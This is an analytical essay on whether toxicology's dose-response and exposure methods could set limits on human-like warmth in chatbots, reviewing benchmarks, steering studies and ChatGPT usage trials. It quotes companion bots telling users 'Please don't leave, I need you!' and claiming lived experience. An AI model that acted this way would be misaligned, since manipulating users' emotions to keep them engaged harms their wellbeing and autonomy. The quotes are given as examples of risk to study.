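# Setting regulatory limits for human-like behaviour in language models with the methods of chemical risk assessment

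## The proposal: safe limits for human-like chatbots

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Replika run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text how to continue a conversation. Many of their replies read as if a person had written them. They use "I", express sympathy, refer back to worries the user mentioned last week and, in some products, profess love. Anthropomorphic behaviour is output in which a model acts or describes itself like a person. A cue is a type of such behaviour, or a design feature that works the same way. In *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising*, Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026) give the examples of first-person pronouns, phrases like "I understand" and "I feel", emojis, names, voices and avatars. The older word, anthropomorphism, refers to the user's habit of attributing human qualities to things that are not human.

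Many people worry that human-like behaviour in chatbots harms some users, but few would want to remove every "I" and "sorry". The question is then how much to allow, which toxicologists have long had to decide for chemicals. They estimate how an effect grows with the dose, choose a size of effect to prevent, and work back to an amount that people may take in. It is an open question whether the same method could set limits for human-like chatbots.

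### A matter of degree

Suppose a user types, "I didn't get the job. Three interviews, and then a form email." A model could answer in any of these ways.

| Warmth | Reply | Cues |
|---|---|---|
| Cool | "Rejection after several interviews is common. Options include asking the employer for feedback and applying for similar posts." | Almost none |
| Warm | "I'm sorry. That's a rotten way to find out after three interviews. Do you want to go over what happened, or leave it for tonight?" | First person, sympathy |
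| Very warm | "My heart sank when I read that. I know how it feels to be passed over. Stay and talk to me, I've been thinking about you all day." | Claimed feelings, claimed experience, bond-building |

All three replies could be followed by the same advice about the next application. The last one is mild compared with replies from some products. *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026) quotes lines from a chatbot acting as a therapist, including "I've lived pieces of this too". *From Bans to Recalls* (Bernstein, 2026) quotes a companion bot's reply to a user who tried to leave, "Please don't leave, I need you!"

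So "is it human-like?" has no yes-or-no answer. Readers would draw the line in different places, and one might object that even the cool reply gives sensible advice in good English. Researchers mostly treat the behaviour as graded. *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025) used a chatbot with high or low emotional expression. At the high setting, its messages about its own errors expressed sorrow, self-blame and helplessness; at the low setting, they only stated what had gone wrong. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (2026) has a four-level scale and places Replika, which claims to "love" and "miss" its users, at Level 3. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied warmth on a continuous numerical scale.

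### The risks people attribute to it

The fullest recent survey comes from Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, who collected twenty-one concerns and sorted them into five overlapping groups:

- **Epistemic:** users overrate what the system knows and stop checking its answers.
- **Affective:** users become attached, feel empathy for something that may feel nothing, or grow easier to manipulate.
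- **Human agency:** users lose skills, or lose control over their own decisions.
- **Normative:** people blame the machine in place of the company behind it, or come to believe that they owe it something.
- **Societal and institutional:** firms use a friendly persona to sell things and collect data, and managers let "the AI decided" stand in for a decision of their own.

Freire and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence under these headings is uneven. On trust, they cite an experiment by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming in which people who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence took more of its advice, while people who credited it with feelings took slightly less. This counts against the assumption that claims of emotion make users credulous, although the study does not establish that the beliefs caused the behaviour. On attachment, Laestadius and colleagues read 582 posts from a Reddit forum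 for Replika users and found some users who put the chatbot's supposed needs ahead of their own. Because the users chose to post, the study cannot show how common this is. Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,131 users of Character.AI, a service for chatting with invented characters, and found lower well-being among those who used it for companionship, particularly when the use was intense. This hints at a dose effect, but it could equally mean that unhappy people look for company. On the loss of skills, nobody has yet shown that human-like design adds to the effect of handing work to a machine.

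*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) describes eighteen product traits that could do damage, such as a relationship with no natural end. It traces how commercial and technical causes could produce each trait and how the trait could lead to harm, and it presents these causal paths as hypotheses for others to test. Ferrario and colleagues reviewed 22 ethical studies and found that most focused mainly on risk, but they also found authors who argue that human-like chatbots can support autonomy, well-being and inclusion.

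A regulator can learn what to look for from a survey like this, but not whether the warm reply in the table is acceptable and the very warm one is not.

### Why anyone wants a number

The bluntest response is a ban. Some American bills would keep minors away from companion bots altogether, and Bernstein, who favours strong measures, concedes that such proposals raise fears of lost innovation and a nanny state. To ban human-like chatbots, lawmakers would also have to define "human-like", which raises the problem of the three replies again.

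Softer rules tend to describe limits with adjectives rather than numbers. Bernstein's public-health scheme would require companies to demonstrate before launch that their products "do not foster excessive use", but she gives no figure for "excessive". Tech Policy Press' *AI Chatbots Are Not Therapists* proposes time limits, daily caps and an end to simulated empathy, without a study to show where the caps should be set. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) calls for a cap on what a chatbot may remember from one emotional conversation to the next, but has no dose-response curve from which to derive it. Freire and colleagues sensibly propose avoiding human-like cues beyond what a system needs for its purpose, but two competent engineers could disagree about which cues the same chatbot needs.

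The gap extends beyond chatbots. According to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), risk-based regulation of AI has become an international norm, yet no major framework specifies what level of risk is acceptable. A measured limit would at least let a firm and its inspector run the same test.

### How chemicals get their limits

Chemical risk assessment has four steps. The first is to identify the hazard: assessors decide from the available studies whether a substance can do harm and what kind. *Carbon Nanotubes* assesses a material that workers may inhale. For this step, it uses only recent animal studies with prolonged inhalation, which most closely matches workplace exposure.

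Next they estimate the dose-response curve, the relation between how much of the substance a body receives and how large or how common the effect is. LibreTexts' *Dose-Response Assessment*, a chapter of an online chemistry textbook, gives an example. In a fairly short animal study, the lowest dose with an adverse effect was 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day. The assessor divides this dose by ten for each of four reasons: people differ from one another, animals differ from people, the study was short, and no dose in it was free of the effect. These divisors, called uncertainty factors, multiply to 10,000. The result, 0.005 milligrams per kilogram per day, is a guidance value, the exposure that assessors judge acceptable for people.

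Assessors next estimate exposure. *Development of Screening Tools for the Interpretation of Chemical Biomonitoring Data* describes how they calculate a daily dose from the concentration of a substance in food, water or air and a scenario of how people come into contact with it. Suppose the substance in the textbook example is found in drinking water at 0.1 milligrams per litre. An adult who weighs 70 kilograms and drinks two litres a day takes in about 0.003 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day.

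The last step is to compare the adult's intake with the guidance value of 0.005. Here the intake is below that value. At 0.3 milligrams per litre, it would be nearly 0.009, which is above the guidance value and would require action.

Many agencies now prefer to start from a benchmark dose. *Standardizing Benchmark Dose Calculations to Improve Science-Based Decisions in Human Health Assessments* (Wignall, Shapiro and colleagues, 2014) defines this as the dose associated with a response level chosen in advance, and applies the method to 880 datasets on 352 chemicals. Toxicologists already derive such doses from changes in behaviour. For *Risk assessment of complex organoarsenic species in food*, a European Food Safety Authority panel used a study of mice that received an arsenic compound at 0, 20, 30 or 50 milligrams per kilogram a day for forty days. One of the responses was how long a mouse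 took to enter a dark chamber, a test of memory. The panel chose a 10% change as the size of effect that mattered, partly because it had no biological reason to choose another figure, and calculated a cautious lower estimate of 3.75 milligrams per kilogram for the dose that produces it. Toxicologists therefore already settle for a convention when they have no biological basis for deciding how much change is too much.

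### Thresholds and limits

People often confuse thresholds with limits. A threshold is a dose below which an effect does not occur, and it exists whether or not anyone has found it. A limit is a number that somebody sets by rule, which can be done even when there is no threshold.

Toxicologists generally assume that cancer-causing chemicals have no threshold, so any dose carries some risk, and regulators set limits by deciding how much risk to accept. LibreTexts gives the example of chlordane, a pesticide, with the accepted lifetime risk set at one cancer death in a million people. Four statistical models estimate the concentration in drinking water that carries this risk at 50, 2, 0.07 and 0.03 micrograms per litre. The highest estimate is more than 1,600 times the lowest for the same chemical.

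Behavioural exposures show the same pattern. *Musculoskeletal symptoms of the upper extremities and the neck*, a cross-sectional study of computer workers, cites a Japanese study of 25,000 office workers by Nakazawa and colleagues. Physical complaints grew steadily with daily hours at a screen, with no threshold, while mental and sleep complaints had a threshold at five hours. A single exposure can therefore have a threshold for one endpoint (the outcome researchers measure) and none for another. For children, *Dose–Response Associations Between Screen-Based Digital Media Use and Anxiety* pooled seven studies and found that the odds of anxiety were 5% higher at one hour of screen use a day than at none, and 60% higher at five hours, with no clear bend in the curve between. This association may arise because anxious children use screens more.

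Official bodies have set numerical limits anyway. *Association between children's intended screen time use and behavior problems in Japan* reports that the World Health Organization recommends at most an hour of screen time a day for children under five, and that Canadian guidelines recommend less than two hours for schoolchildren. *Interaction of Long Working Hours and Sense of Coherence* cites the 48-hour cap on the working week in international labour conventions. So regulators could limit chatbot warmth even if no safe level were found, though setting a limit would not prove that all warmth below it is harmless.

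### The argument in seven premises

Set out in full, the case for treating anthropomorphic behaviour like a chemical runs as follows.

1. Testers can put the behaviour on a scale that means the same across models and testers.
2. Researchers can measure exposure, which is how much of the behaviour reaches a person, counting its intensity, duration and frequency.
3. Exposure causes an effect, and the effect follows a curve that researchers can estimate.
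4. People can agree on a size of effect as the one to prevent.
5. Assessors can combine the effects of several cues.
6. A numerical factor can cover people more sensitive than those in the trials.
7. Regulators can hold firms to the result.

Therefore, regulators can set limits for anthropomorphic behaviour as they do for chemicals.

The proposal needs its seven premises mainly because of the words "as they do for chemicals". Setting a limit that way means deriving it from a measured curve, so that another assessor with the same data and conventions would reach a similar number. A health agency could announce that nobody should spend more than an hour a day with a companion bot with hardly any of these premises, but that limit would be a judgement, though perhaps a wise one.

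Toxicologists can take some of these premises almost for granted. A milligram is the same quantity in every laboratory, and few people dispute that liver damage is harmful. Warmth has no such unit, and reasonable people disagree about whether it is bad to feel sad when a conversation with a chatbot ends. The fifth premise matters because cues seldom occur alone. The very warm reply in the table, for example, contains at least three in three sentences. The sixth premise matters because the adults who sign up for a trial are unlikely to be the users regulators worry about most.

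### Doubts, and the search for a precedent

Some experts in the method are wary of applying it to AI. In *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) recommend using the concepts of dose and exposure from air pollution research to study AI's effects on health. They also warn that the dose-response relationship is unknown and probably does not run in one direction, with benefits at moderate levels and harms at the extremes. A chatbot adapts to each user, so two people who spend the same hours on the same product do not receive the same exposure, and the developer may replace the model partway through a study. They also worry that comparing AI to pollution makes ordinary use look like an illness.

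The tests themselves may also be unreliable. *Bounding the Black Box* cites work by Stanovsky and colleagues in which trivial changes to a prompt's format, but not its meaning, switched leading models between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5 to 20 percent of the time. If warmth scores vary as much, a model could pass an inspection and exceed the limit in ordinary use. A limit can also look exact when, as with chlordane, choosing a different mathematical model would change it a thousandfold.

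No regulator or published paper appears to have proposed a benchmark dose for chatbot behaviour, and searches of preprints, the medical literature and the wider web up to December 2026 found none. Parikh and colleagues come closest in outlook but set no limit. Kirk and colleagues measured dose-response curves and quote the maxim that the dose is the poison, but they also propose no limit. *Adolescents & Anthropomorphic AI* (2026) describes an attempt to rate human-like cues and to find where risk "tips" even though the advice remains reasonable. This is close to asking for a threshold, but the ratings are not yet linked to a dose.

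## Measuring how human-like a reply is

Four kinds of measure could supply the common scale that the first premise requires. Testers can count how often a behaviour occurs in a model's messages, have another model rate how strong it is, ask people how human-like the messages seem, or look at activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it writes. All four describe a model's output but not how much of it reaches a person, so a chatbot gets the same score whether its user reads one message a week or two hundred a day.

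### Counting behaviours

AnthroBench, the most thorough count so far, comes from Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*. It covers fourteen behaviours in four groups:

- **Claims to be a person:** sentience, a personal history, personal relationships, first-person pronouns.
- **Claims to have inner states:** desires, emotions, agency.
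- **Claims to have a body:** physical form, movement, senses.
- **Relationship-building:** empathy, validation (affirming what the user feels or thinks), relatability (sharing similar experiences), and open reference to a friendship or romance with the user.

The team wrote 30 opening questions for each of the four groups, such as "What was your favourite thing to do as a child?" Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro then adapted each of the 120 questions to eight situations, two each from friendship, life coaching, career development and general planning. That made 960 opening prompts. The same model played the user in a five-turn conversation from each prompt, so each chatbot tested produced 4,800 messages.

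Three judge models (Gemini 1.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo) labelled every message yes or no for thirteen of the behaviours. Each judge did this three times, and its most frequent answer became its vote. The majority vote among the three judges became the final label. A simple program counted the pronouns. The resulting profile gives the share of a model's messages that show each behaviour.

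The four chatbots tested had similar profiles. More than half of each chatbot's messages contained validation and first-person pronouns, and human-like behaviour was most common in friendship and life-coaching conversations. For nine of the fourteen behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening reply, so a test with single questions would miss much of this behaviour. Using other models to simulate the user changed the frequencies but not the order of the four groups.

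To test the judge models' labels, 37 human raters checked 924 messages, with three raters per message. On empathy, the raters agreed with each other only 56% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.11 for empathy and highest for personal history, at 0.62. Alpha can be low for rare behaviours even when raters usually agree. Raters agreed 96% of the time about open references to a relationship, nearly always that there was none, but alpha was only 0.10. The judge models agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another, which is reassuring for claims about a childhood or a body but less so for empathy, where people often disagreed. The judges' precision, roughly how often their labels matched the majority of raters, was 0.64 for empathy and more than 0.85 for most behaviours.

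Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether the counts match what users perceive. They had 1,101 people talk for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro. The first was allowed every behaviour on the list, including agreeing to go for a run with the user, while the second was forbidden even to say "I". On a four-question survey of human-likeness, scored from 1 to 5, the first version averaged 4.00 and the second 3.25. Participants who talked to the first version also described the chatbot in language closer to that used for a person. This suggests that people notice the difference between a great deal of this behaviour and almost none. But the experiment compared only the extremes and changed all the behaviours at once, so we can't infer from it whether users would notice a rise in empathy from 20% of messages to 30%.

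The larger problem for a dose is that AnthroBench labels each behaviour as present or absent, so it measures how often a behaviour occurs but hardly measures how strong it is. In the job-rejection example, "I'm sorry" and "My heart sank when I read that" each count as one message with empathy. The very warm reply would also count under emotions and relatability, so the profile would reflect some of the difference. Yet a model that writes "I'm glad" in 5% of its messages and one that writes "I adore you" in 5% could get the same figure for emotions.

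The models in the original run also date from 2024. Later work has used the test on newer models, though for other purposes. *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour* (2026) tracks how training a model on a value such as honesty or humour changes its anthropomorphic language. In *Beyond Small Talk*, Kwok, Ning and colleagues (2026) applied AnthroBench and two similar tests to conversations in which a simulated user confided to varying degrees. They kept the current message equally personal and varied the earlier conversation. The models' replies still differed, mainly in whether they accepted or challenged the user's view, and the difference often lasted several turns after the conversation returned to trivial matters. Testers using different scripts could therefore get different counts from the same model.

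In *COMPANIONSIM*, Anthis, Díaz and Shelby (2026) instead instructed Gemini 2.5 Flash to write conversations in which the chatbot showed a chosen behaviour, then used the same model to judge whether it was there. Their 2,240 conversations cover thirteen companionship behaviours, two that work against companionship (dismissing the user and mentioning that it is an AI) and a control with no instruction. The judge detected the intended behaviour in 84% of cases, including 98% of the claims to a relationship with the user but only 56% of the moral pronouncements. It also detected validation in 57% of the conversations written without an instruction to include it. An ordinary chatbot shows some of the behaviour by default, so a control with no instruction is not equivalent to the zero-dose group in a toxicology study.

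### Rating how strong it is

A judge model can also give a score instead of a yes or no. Yong, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering*, did this for eight emotions. They extracted a direction for each emotion by comparing a model's activations during neutral and emotional answers. They then added that direction to the activations as the model wrote, scaled by a steering multiplier. GPT-4o scored the results from 0 to 100 with a rubric that ran from no emotion at 0, through "noticeable" in the middle, to "very strong, unmistakable" above 80. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, the average score rose from 69.5 without steering to 72.5, 76.2 and 84.2 at multipliers of 5, 10 and 50.

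Two people rated a sample of the answers with the same rubric. Their scores correlated at 0.83 with each other, and the average of their scores correlated at 0.75 with GPT-4o's. The figure for sadness was only 0.57. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports a similar check for flattery, scored from 1 to 9. On 160 conversations, a judge model's ratings correlated with people's at least as well as two people's ratings did with each other. A judge model can evidently rank replies roughly as people would.

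An average score can hide failures. In *Toward Anthropomorphic Dialogue* (2026), a project that tries to make chatbots more human-like, many models scored high on average but seldom met every requirement of a scenario. A regulator would have the opposite problem, where a chatbot has a moderate average score but sends a few alarming messages.

### Asking people

Judge models are a cheap substitute for human readers, but asking readers directly may be better. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2025) had 190 people rate texts from a steered Llama 3 model. The study covered six emotions and eight steering strengths, from 0 to 0.35. Participants rated the intensity of each emotion from 0 to 7, in steps of 0.1.

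| Emotion | Mean rating, unsteered | Mean rating at 0.35 | Agreement, one rater | Agreement, mean of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 | 0.43 | 0.87 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 | 0.42 | 0.85 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 | 0.33 | 0.79 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 | 0.05 | 0.28 |

The agreement figures are intraclass correlations, which approach 1 when raters give the same texts the same scores. A single reader's scores are unreliable, but the average of ten readers' scores is reasonably reliable for everything except surprise. This supports the premise, because a regulator could hire a panel.

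Diallo and colleagues also ran a small emotion classifier over the same texts. Its scores correlated with the human averages (above 0.97 for disgust, fear and sadness), but the levels differed. People saw a fair amount of joy in the unsteered text, while the classifier detected almost none. The classifier's highest scores for disgust and fear were close to its maximum, but no human average reached 5 out of 7. Readers also saw emotions together, rating text steered towards anger as more disgusted and sadder too.

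How human-like a reply is depends on who judges it and what they are asked. Anthis and colleagues had 3,646 people in the United States, Britain, India and Nigeria read their simulated conversations. These readers rated chatbots with companionship behaviours as slightly less human-like than the control. This seems to contradict the AnthroBench experiment, where more such behaviour made the chatbot seem more human. The most likely explanation is that the AnthroBench participants talked to the chatbot themselves, while the others read somebody else's conversation, in which "my darling" may come across as fake. The controls also differed, since one study used an ordinary chatbot and the other used a chatbot that could not say "I". Under either explanation, the number of human-like cues in a text and how human it seems are different quantities, and a rule would have to specify which one it limits.

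### Reading the activations

In principle, a tester could measure how human-like a reply is from the model's internal activations, without using judges or readers. Yong and colleagues trained simple classifiers on activations from each layer of a model to distinguish posts by people with signs of depression from other posts. Accuracy rose steeply from the middle layers on, which indicates that the activations contain information about emotion. However, the classifiers detected emotion in text the model received, not warmth in its own replies.

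The steering multiplier measures how strongly an experimenter steers a particular model in a particular way. The experimenter can set it exactly, and Kirk and colleagues used one as the dose in their trial after calibrating it for their model. But multipliers from different studies can't be compared directly. Yong and colleagues went up to 50 and Diallo and colleagues to 0.35, but the two teams built their steering directions differently, and one changed only the last layer while the other changed all of them. At a multiplier of zero the model is not steered, but its replies can still be warm, as the joy ratings show. The multiplier therefore can't be used to inspect a finished product that nobody has steered, and an inspector who wants to read any activations needs access to the model's internals.

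### Why 8 is not twice 4

Toxicologists do arithmetic with doses, and that arithmetic is valid only on some scales. An ordinal scale gives only the order, as with places in a race, where the gap between first and second may be a second or an hour. An interval scale has equal steps but an arbitrary zero, as with degrees Celsius. A ratio scale, such as milligrams, has equal steps and a zero that means none of the thing being measured. "Twice" and "a tenth" are meaningful only on a ratio scale.

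Suppose a judge scores warmth from 1 to 10 and gives the warm reply to the job-seeker a 4 and the very warm one an 8, so the second seems twice as warm as the first. If the tester had numbered the same ten steps from 0 to 9, the same replies would have scored 3 and 7, and the second would seem 2.3 times as warm. If the steps ran from 11 to 20, the scores would be 14 and 18, and the second would seem 1.3 times as warm.

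Ibrahim and colleagues write that the human-likeness rating was 14.9% higher for the more human-like chatbot. They evidently divided the gap between the averages, 0.745 before rounding, by 5, the top of the scale. Dividing by the lower average, which is what "higher" usually means, gives 23%. If the scale had been numbered from 0 to 4, the same answers would give 33% by that method. It is safer to say that the averages differed by about three quarters of a point.

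Even that assumes that the points on the scale are equally spaced, which nobody has shown for GPT-4o's 0-to-100 emotion scale, although it does have a defined zero, unlike most such scales. In the Qwen results, ten times the steering (50 against 5) produced about five times the gain in score. The text may have become only five times as emotional, or the judge may give strongly emotional replies similar scores near the top of the scale, as the classifier in the study of human readers seems to have done. The scores don't show which explanation is right. They also don't always rise with more steering. Llama 3.1's disgust score went from 51 without steering to 62 at a multiplier of 5, then fell to 54 at 10.

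Dividing a warmth score by an uncertainty factor can produce an unusable limit. If a trial found harm at a score of 8 and assessors divided by ten, the limit would be 0.8. That is below the lowest score on the scale, so even the least warm reply would exceed it. Dividing temperatures causes a similar problem, because the result depends on the scale. A tenth of 20 °C is 2 °C, but 20 °C is also 68 °F, and a tenth of that is 6.8 °F, or about −14 °C.

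Counts avoid this problem. A model that claims feelings in 20% of its messages does so twice as often as one that claims them in 10%, and dividing the 20% rate by ten gives 2%. Doubling the rate need not double the harm, just as doubling a dose need not double its effect. Counts work for only one behaviour at a time, because adding up all fourteen would treat a pronoun and a declaration of love as equal amounts of the same substance.

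| Measure | Example | What the number supports |
|---|---|---|
| Share of messages with one behaviour | 20% | Doubling and dividing |
| Rating by a judge or reader | 8 out of 10 | Order, and differences if someone shows the steps are equal |
| Steering multiplier | 0.2 | Doubling and dividing the push on one model, not its warmth |

### Changing the judge, the language or the reader

A scale must also give comparable results when the judge models change, since commercial models are released and withdrawn over time. Kwok and colleagues replaced all three of AnthroBench's judges, so their counts are not comparable with the original ones. The choice of judge matters because precision varies between models. Among the original judges, precision on claims of sentience was 0.81 for Gemini 1.5 Flash and 0.52 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

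In *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models*, Chawla and Dhiman (2026) made a chatbot character more distant by turning up a single neuron, then had three judge models rate its distance from 1 to 5. The judges' averages for the same replies were 2.92, 2.96 and 2.58. If a rule set the limit at 2.75, the result would depend on which judge was used. High correlation between judges doesn't prevent this, because two judges can correlate perfectly even if one scores every reply higher by the same amount. A regulator would need to specify which judge to use, preferably one with downloadable weights so that it can keep a copy, and test any replacement on a set of reference replies.

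AnthroBench is in English, which leaves a gap in the evidence for other languages. Its designers expect that pronouns will carry over to other languages better than norms of empathy and validation, but even pronouns may not carry over well. A Spanish chatbot that apologises with "lo siento" uses no word for "I", so a pronoun counter built like the English one would record nothing. Baseline ratings also differ among English speakers. In the CompanionSim study, Nigerian readers rated all the chatbots as more human-like than American readers did, although the companionship behaviours shifted ratings by similar amounts in all four countries.

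It is also doubtful that judges respond to what users notice. A human reviewer compared Chawla and Dhiman's distant replies blind with control replies and picked the distant ones whenever there was a noticeable difference. But many pairs seemed "about the same" to the reviewer, although all three judge models had scored a clear gap on average. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all of them AI experts or technical practitioners, and 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. The question was about models in general, not warmth, so this is weak evidence about companion bots. Still, users seem to go partly by the flow and speed of a conversation, which a judge model cannot assess when it reads one message at a time.

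### Counting the messages that go too far

To get a number that can be meaningfully divided from a scale that only ranks, testers could pick a reference reply, such as the very warm one, have the judge decide whether each message is at least that warm, and report the share that are. The judge then only has to rank, and the share is a true ratio. People can make overall judgements like this reasonably well. In *HumT DumT* (2025), which presents an automatic score for human-like tone, four annotators decided whether texts sounded human-like and agreed with a kappa above 0.6, far higher than AnthroBench's raters reached on empathy. With a fixed judge, a fixed script and one language, the first premise looks achievable for a measure like this, but it fails for raw warmth scores as soon as anyone divides them.

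False positives can distort the share of messages over the threshold when that share is low. Suppose a trial linked harm to a chatbot with 8% of its messages over the threshold, and assessors divided that share by ten to set a limit of 0.8%. In a test the size of AnthroBench, the limit would be 38 messages out of 4,800. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless message in a hundred would flag 48 messages from a chatbot with none over the threshold, and the chatbot would fail. People could fix this fairly easily by checking the flagged messages, since ten people could read 48 messages in an afternoon.

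## Measuring how much of it reaches a person

The second premise requires researchers to measure exposure. A chatbot's intensity is like the concentration of the chemical in the drinking-water example, and exposure is like the adult's daily intake. Someone who uses a very warm companion bot once a month may encounter less warmth overall than someone who works all day with a mildly warm office assistant.

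Toxicologists also separate the amount that reaches a person from the amount the body takes up. *Some Notes on the History of Haber's Law* (Witschi, 1999) translates a 1921 paper in which the German toxicologist Ferdinand Flury did this for poison gas. To get the amount an animal takes in, Flury multiplied the concentration in the air by the minutes the animal breathes it and the volume it breathes per minute. He then divided by body weight. He assumed that breathing volume relative to body weight was about the same for every animal of a species, so he could leave it out of the formula.

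Users don't all take in the same amount of a chatbot's human-like behaviour. One may skim past "I've been thinking about you all day" while another reads it four times. A blood test can show how much of a chemical the body has absorbed, but the closest substitute for a chatbot is to ask users what they made of its messages.

### Combining intensity with time

The simplest way to combine intensity and time is to multiply them. The German chemist Fritz Haber did this to compare war gases. Under Haber's rule, a gas has the same effect whenever its concentration multiplied by the exposure time is the same. His figure for the phosgene needed to kill a cat was 450, so 45 milligrams per cubic metre for 10 minutes should be as lethal as 10 milligrams per cubic metre for 45 minutes.

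Other gases do not follow this rule. In Flury's experiments with hydrocyanic acid, a cat died after two minutes at 500 milligrams, a product of 1,000, while another survived forty minutes at 150, a product of 6,000. Flury attributed this to the body's ability to detoxify small amounts as they arrive.

Toxicologists now often use Cⁿ × t, where C is the concentration, t is the time and n is a number fitted to the data. Haber's rule, C × t, is the case where n is 1. If n is 2, doubling the concentration has the same effect as quadrupling the time. Ten Berge and colleagues re-analysed old experiments on industrial chemicals in *Concentration-time mortality response relationship of irritant and systemically acting vapours and gases* (1986), and found that Cⁿ × t often predicted deaths very well where C × t did not. According to the National Research Council's *Standing Operating Procedures for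 Developing Acute Exposure Guideline Levels for Hazardous Chemicals* (2001), ten Berge's values of n ran from 0.8 to 3.5, with about 90% between 1 and 3. Snyder later estimated a range of 0.77 to 3.62 in *Statistical analysis of concentration-time extrapolation factors for acute inhalation exposures*.

Suppose user A talks for 10 minutes a day to a chatbot with an intensity of 6, and user B talks for 120 minutes a day to one with an intensity of 3.

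| n | User A | User B | Larger exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 360 | B |
| 2 | 360 | 1,080 | B |
| 3 | 2,160 | 3,240 | B |
| 4 | 12,960 | 9,720 | A |

A's chatbot is twice as intense as B's, but B talks for twelve times as long, so A has the larger exposure only if n is above about 3.6, where 2ⁿ equals 12. That is at the very top of the range for gases, so B would have the larger exposure if warmth behaved like a typical gas. But no one knows n for chatbots. It could be high if one declaration of love does more harm than a month of mild sympathy, or below 1 if the harm comes mainly from habit.

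The calculation also assumes a ratio scale. If the 6 and the 3 come from a judge's 1-to-10 rating and the tester renumbers the steps from 0 to 9, they become 5 and 2. At an n of 3, A's exposure is then 1,250 and B's is 960, so A now has the higher exposure even though only the numbering has changed.

Counting messages avoids the numbering problem. If 2% of a chatbot's messages are at least as warm as a reference reply, someone who reads 200 messages a day receives four such messages a day, and someone who reads ten receives one every five days. A weekly count would still be seven whether these messages all came in one evening or one came each night.

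Even for a single chemical, n can depend on the endpoint. Witschi describes experiments with ozone in which the amount of protein in the lungs followed Haber's rule, while cell renewal in the airways depended mainly on concentration. Loneliness and distress at separation might likewise need different measures of exposure. Toxicology offers little guidance here, because most of its values of n come from data on deaths. The National Research Council's committee found no chemical with rigorous data for deriving n for mild effects such as discomfort.

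How exposure should be measured also depends on whether people recover between doses. Witschi recounts a 1948 study of a dye called butter yellow, in which rats developed liver tumours after about 1,000 milligrams in total, whether they received it over 34 days or 350. The damage added up because it did not heal. Researchers should measure exposure to a warm chatbot per day if its effects fade overnight, and over months or years if they build up.

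### What OpenAI and MIT measured

The most detailed attempt to measure exposure on a real product is *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The researchers ran 25 automatic classifiers over more than 3 million conversations. Each classifier is a language model that answers a question, such as whether the user is seeking comfort or whether the chatbot has used a pet name.

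The team compared two groups of people who used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, a feature for spoken conversation. One was a random sample, and the other was "power users", who had been among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. Power users' conversations triggered all the classifiers more often, and the one for pet names more than twice as often. About 400 users had also answered a survey, and those who considered ChatGPT a friend tended to trigger the classifiers more, which is some reason to trust the labels.

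Emotional use was very unevenly spread even among the power users. In a sample of about 6,000 who mostly spoke English, the majority triggered most of the classifiers in less than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. An average across users would therefore be a poor estimate of the highest exposures. Over the three months of tracking, rates stayed flat or fell for most users but rose for a small group.

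*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the randomised trial that went with this analysis. The researchers asked 2,539 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 finished. They randomly assigned each person one of three versions: text, a neutral voice with a formal manner, or an engaging voice with instructions to express feelings. They also randomly assigned personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice. Questionnaires measured loneliness, socialising with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic (compulsive or excessive) use.

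Participants averaged 5.32 minutes a day, with individual averages from 1.01 to 27.65. Most talked for about as long as the researchers had asked, and a few talked for far longer. The most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users was the engaging voice with a free choice of topic. User B's two hours a day is more than four times the highest average in the trial, so the trial provides little evidence about users like B.

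The minutes of use are estimates. If a participant sent the next message within a minute, the researchers counted the whole gap as use, and otherwise they counted 15 seconds. Three minutes spent composing a message would therefore count as 15 seconds. When the researchers checked this method against the actual length of voice conversations, it tended to underestimate the time.

Still, the trial shows why intensity and exposure need separate measurements. Fang and colleagues used classifiers to find the share of the chatbot's messages that were empathetic. Multiplying that share by the average minutes of use gives a rough exposure, with n set to 1.

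| Version | Empathetic messages | Minutes a day | Share × minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 47% | 4.35 | 2.1 |
| Neutral voice | 29% | 5.56 | 1.6 |
| Engaging voice | 43% | 6.16 | 2.6 |

Text was the most empathetic version, but people with the engaging voice probably received more empathy because they talked for longer.

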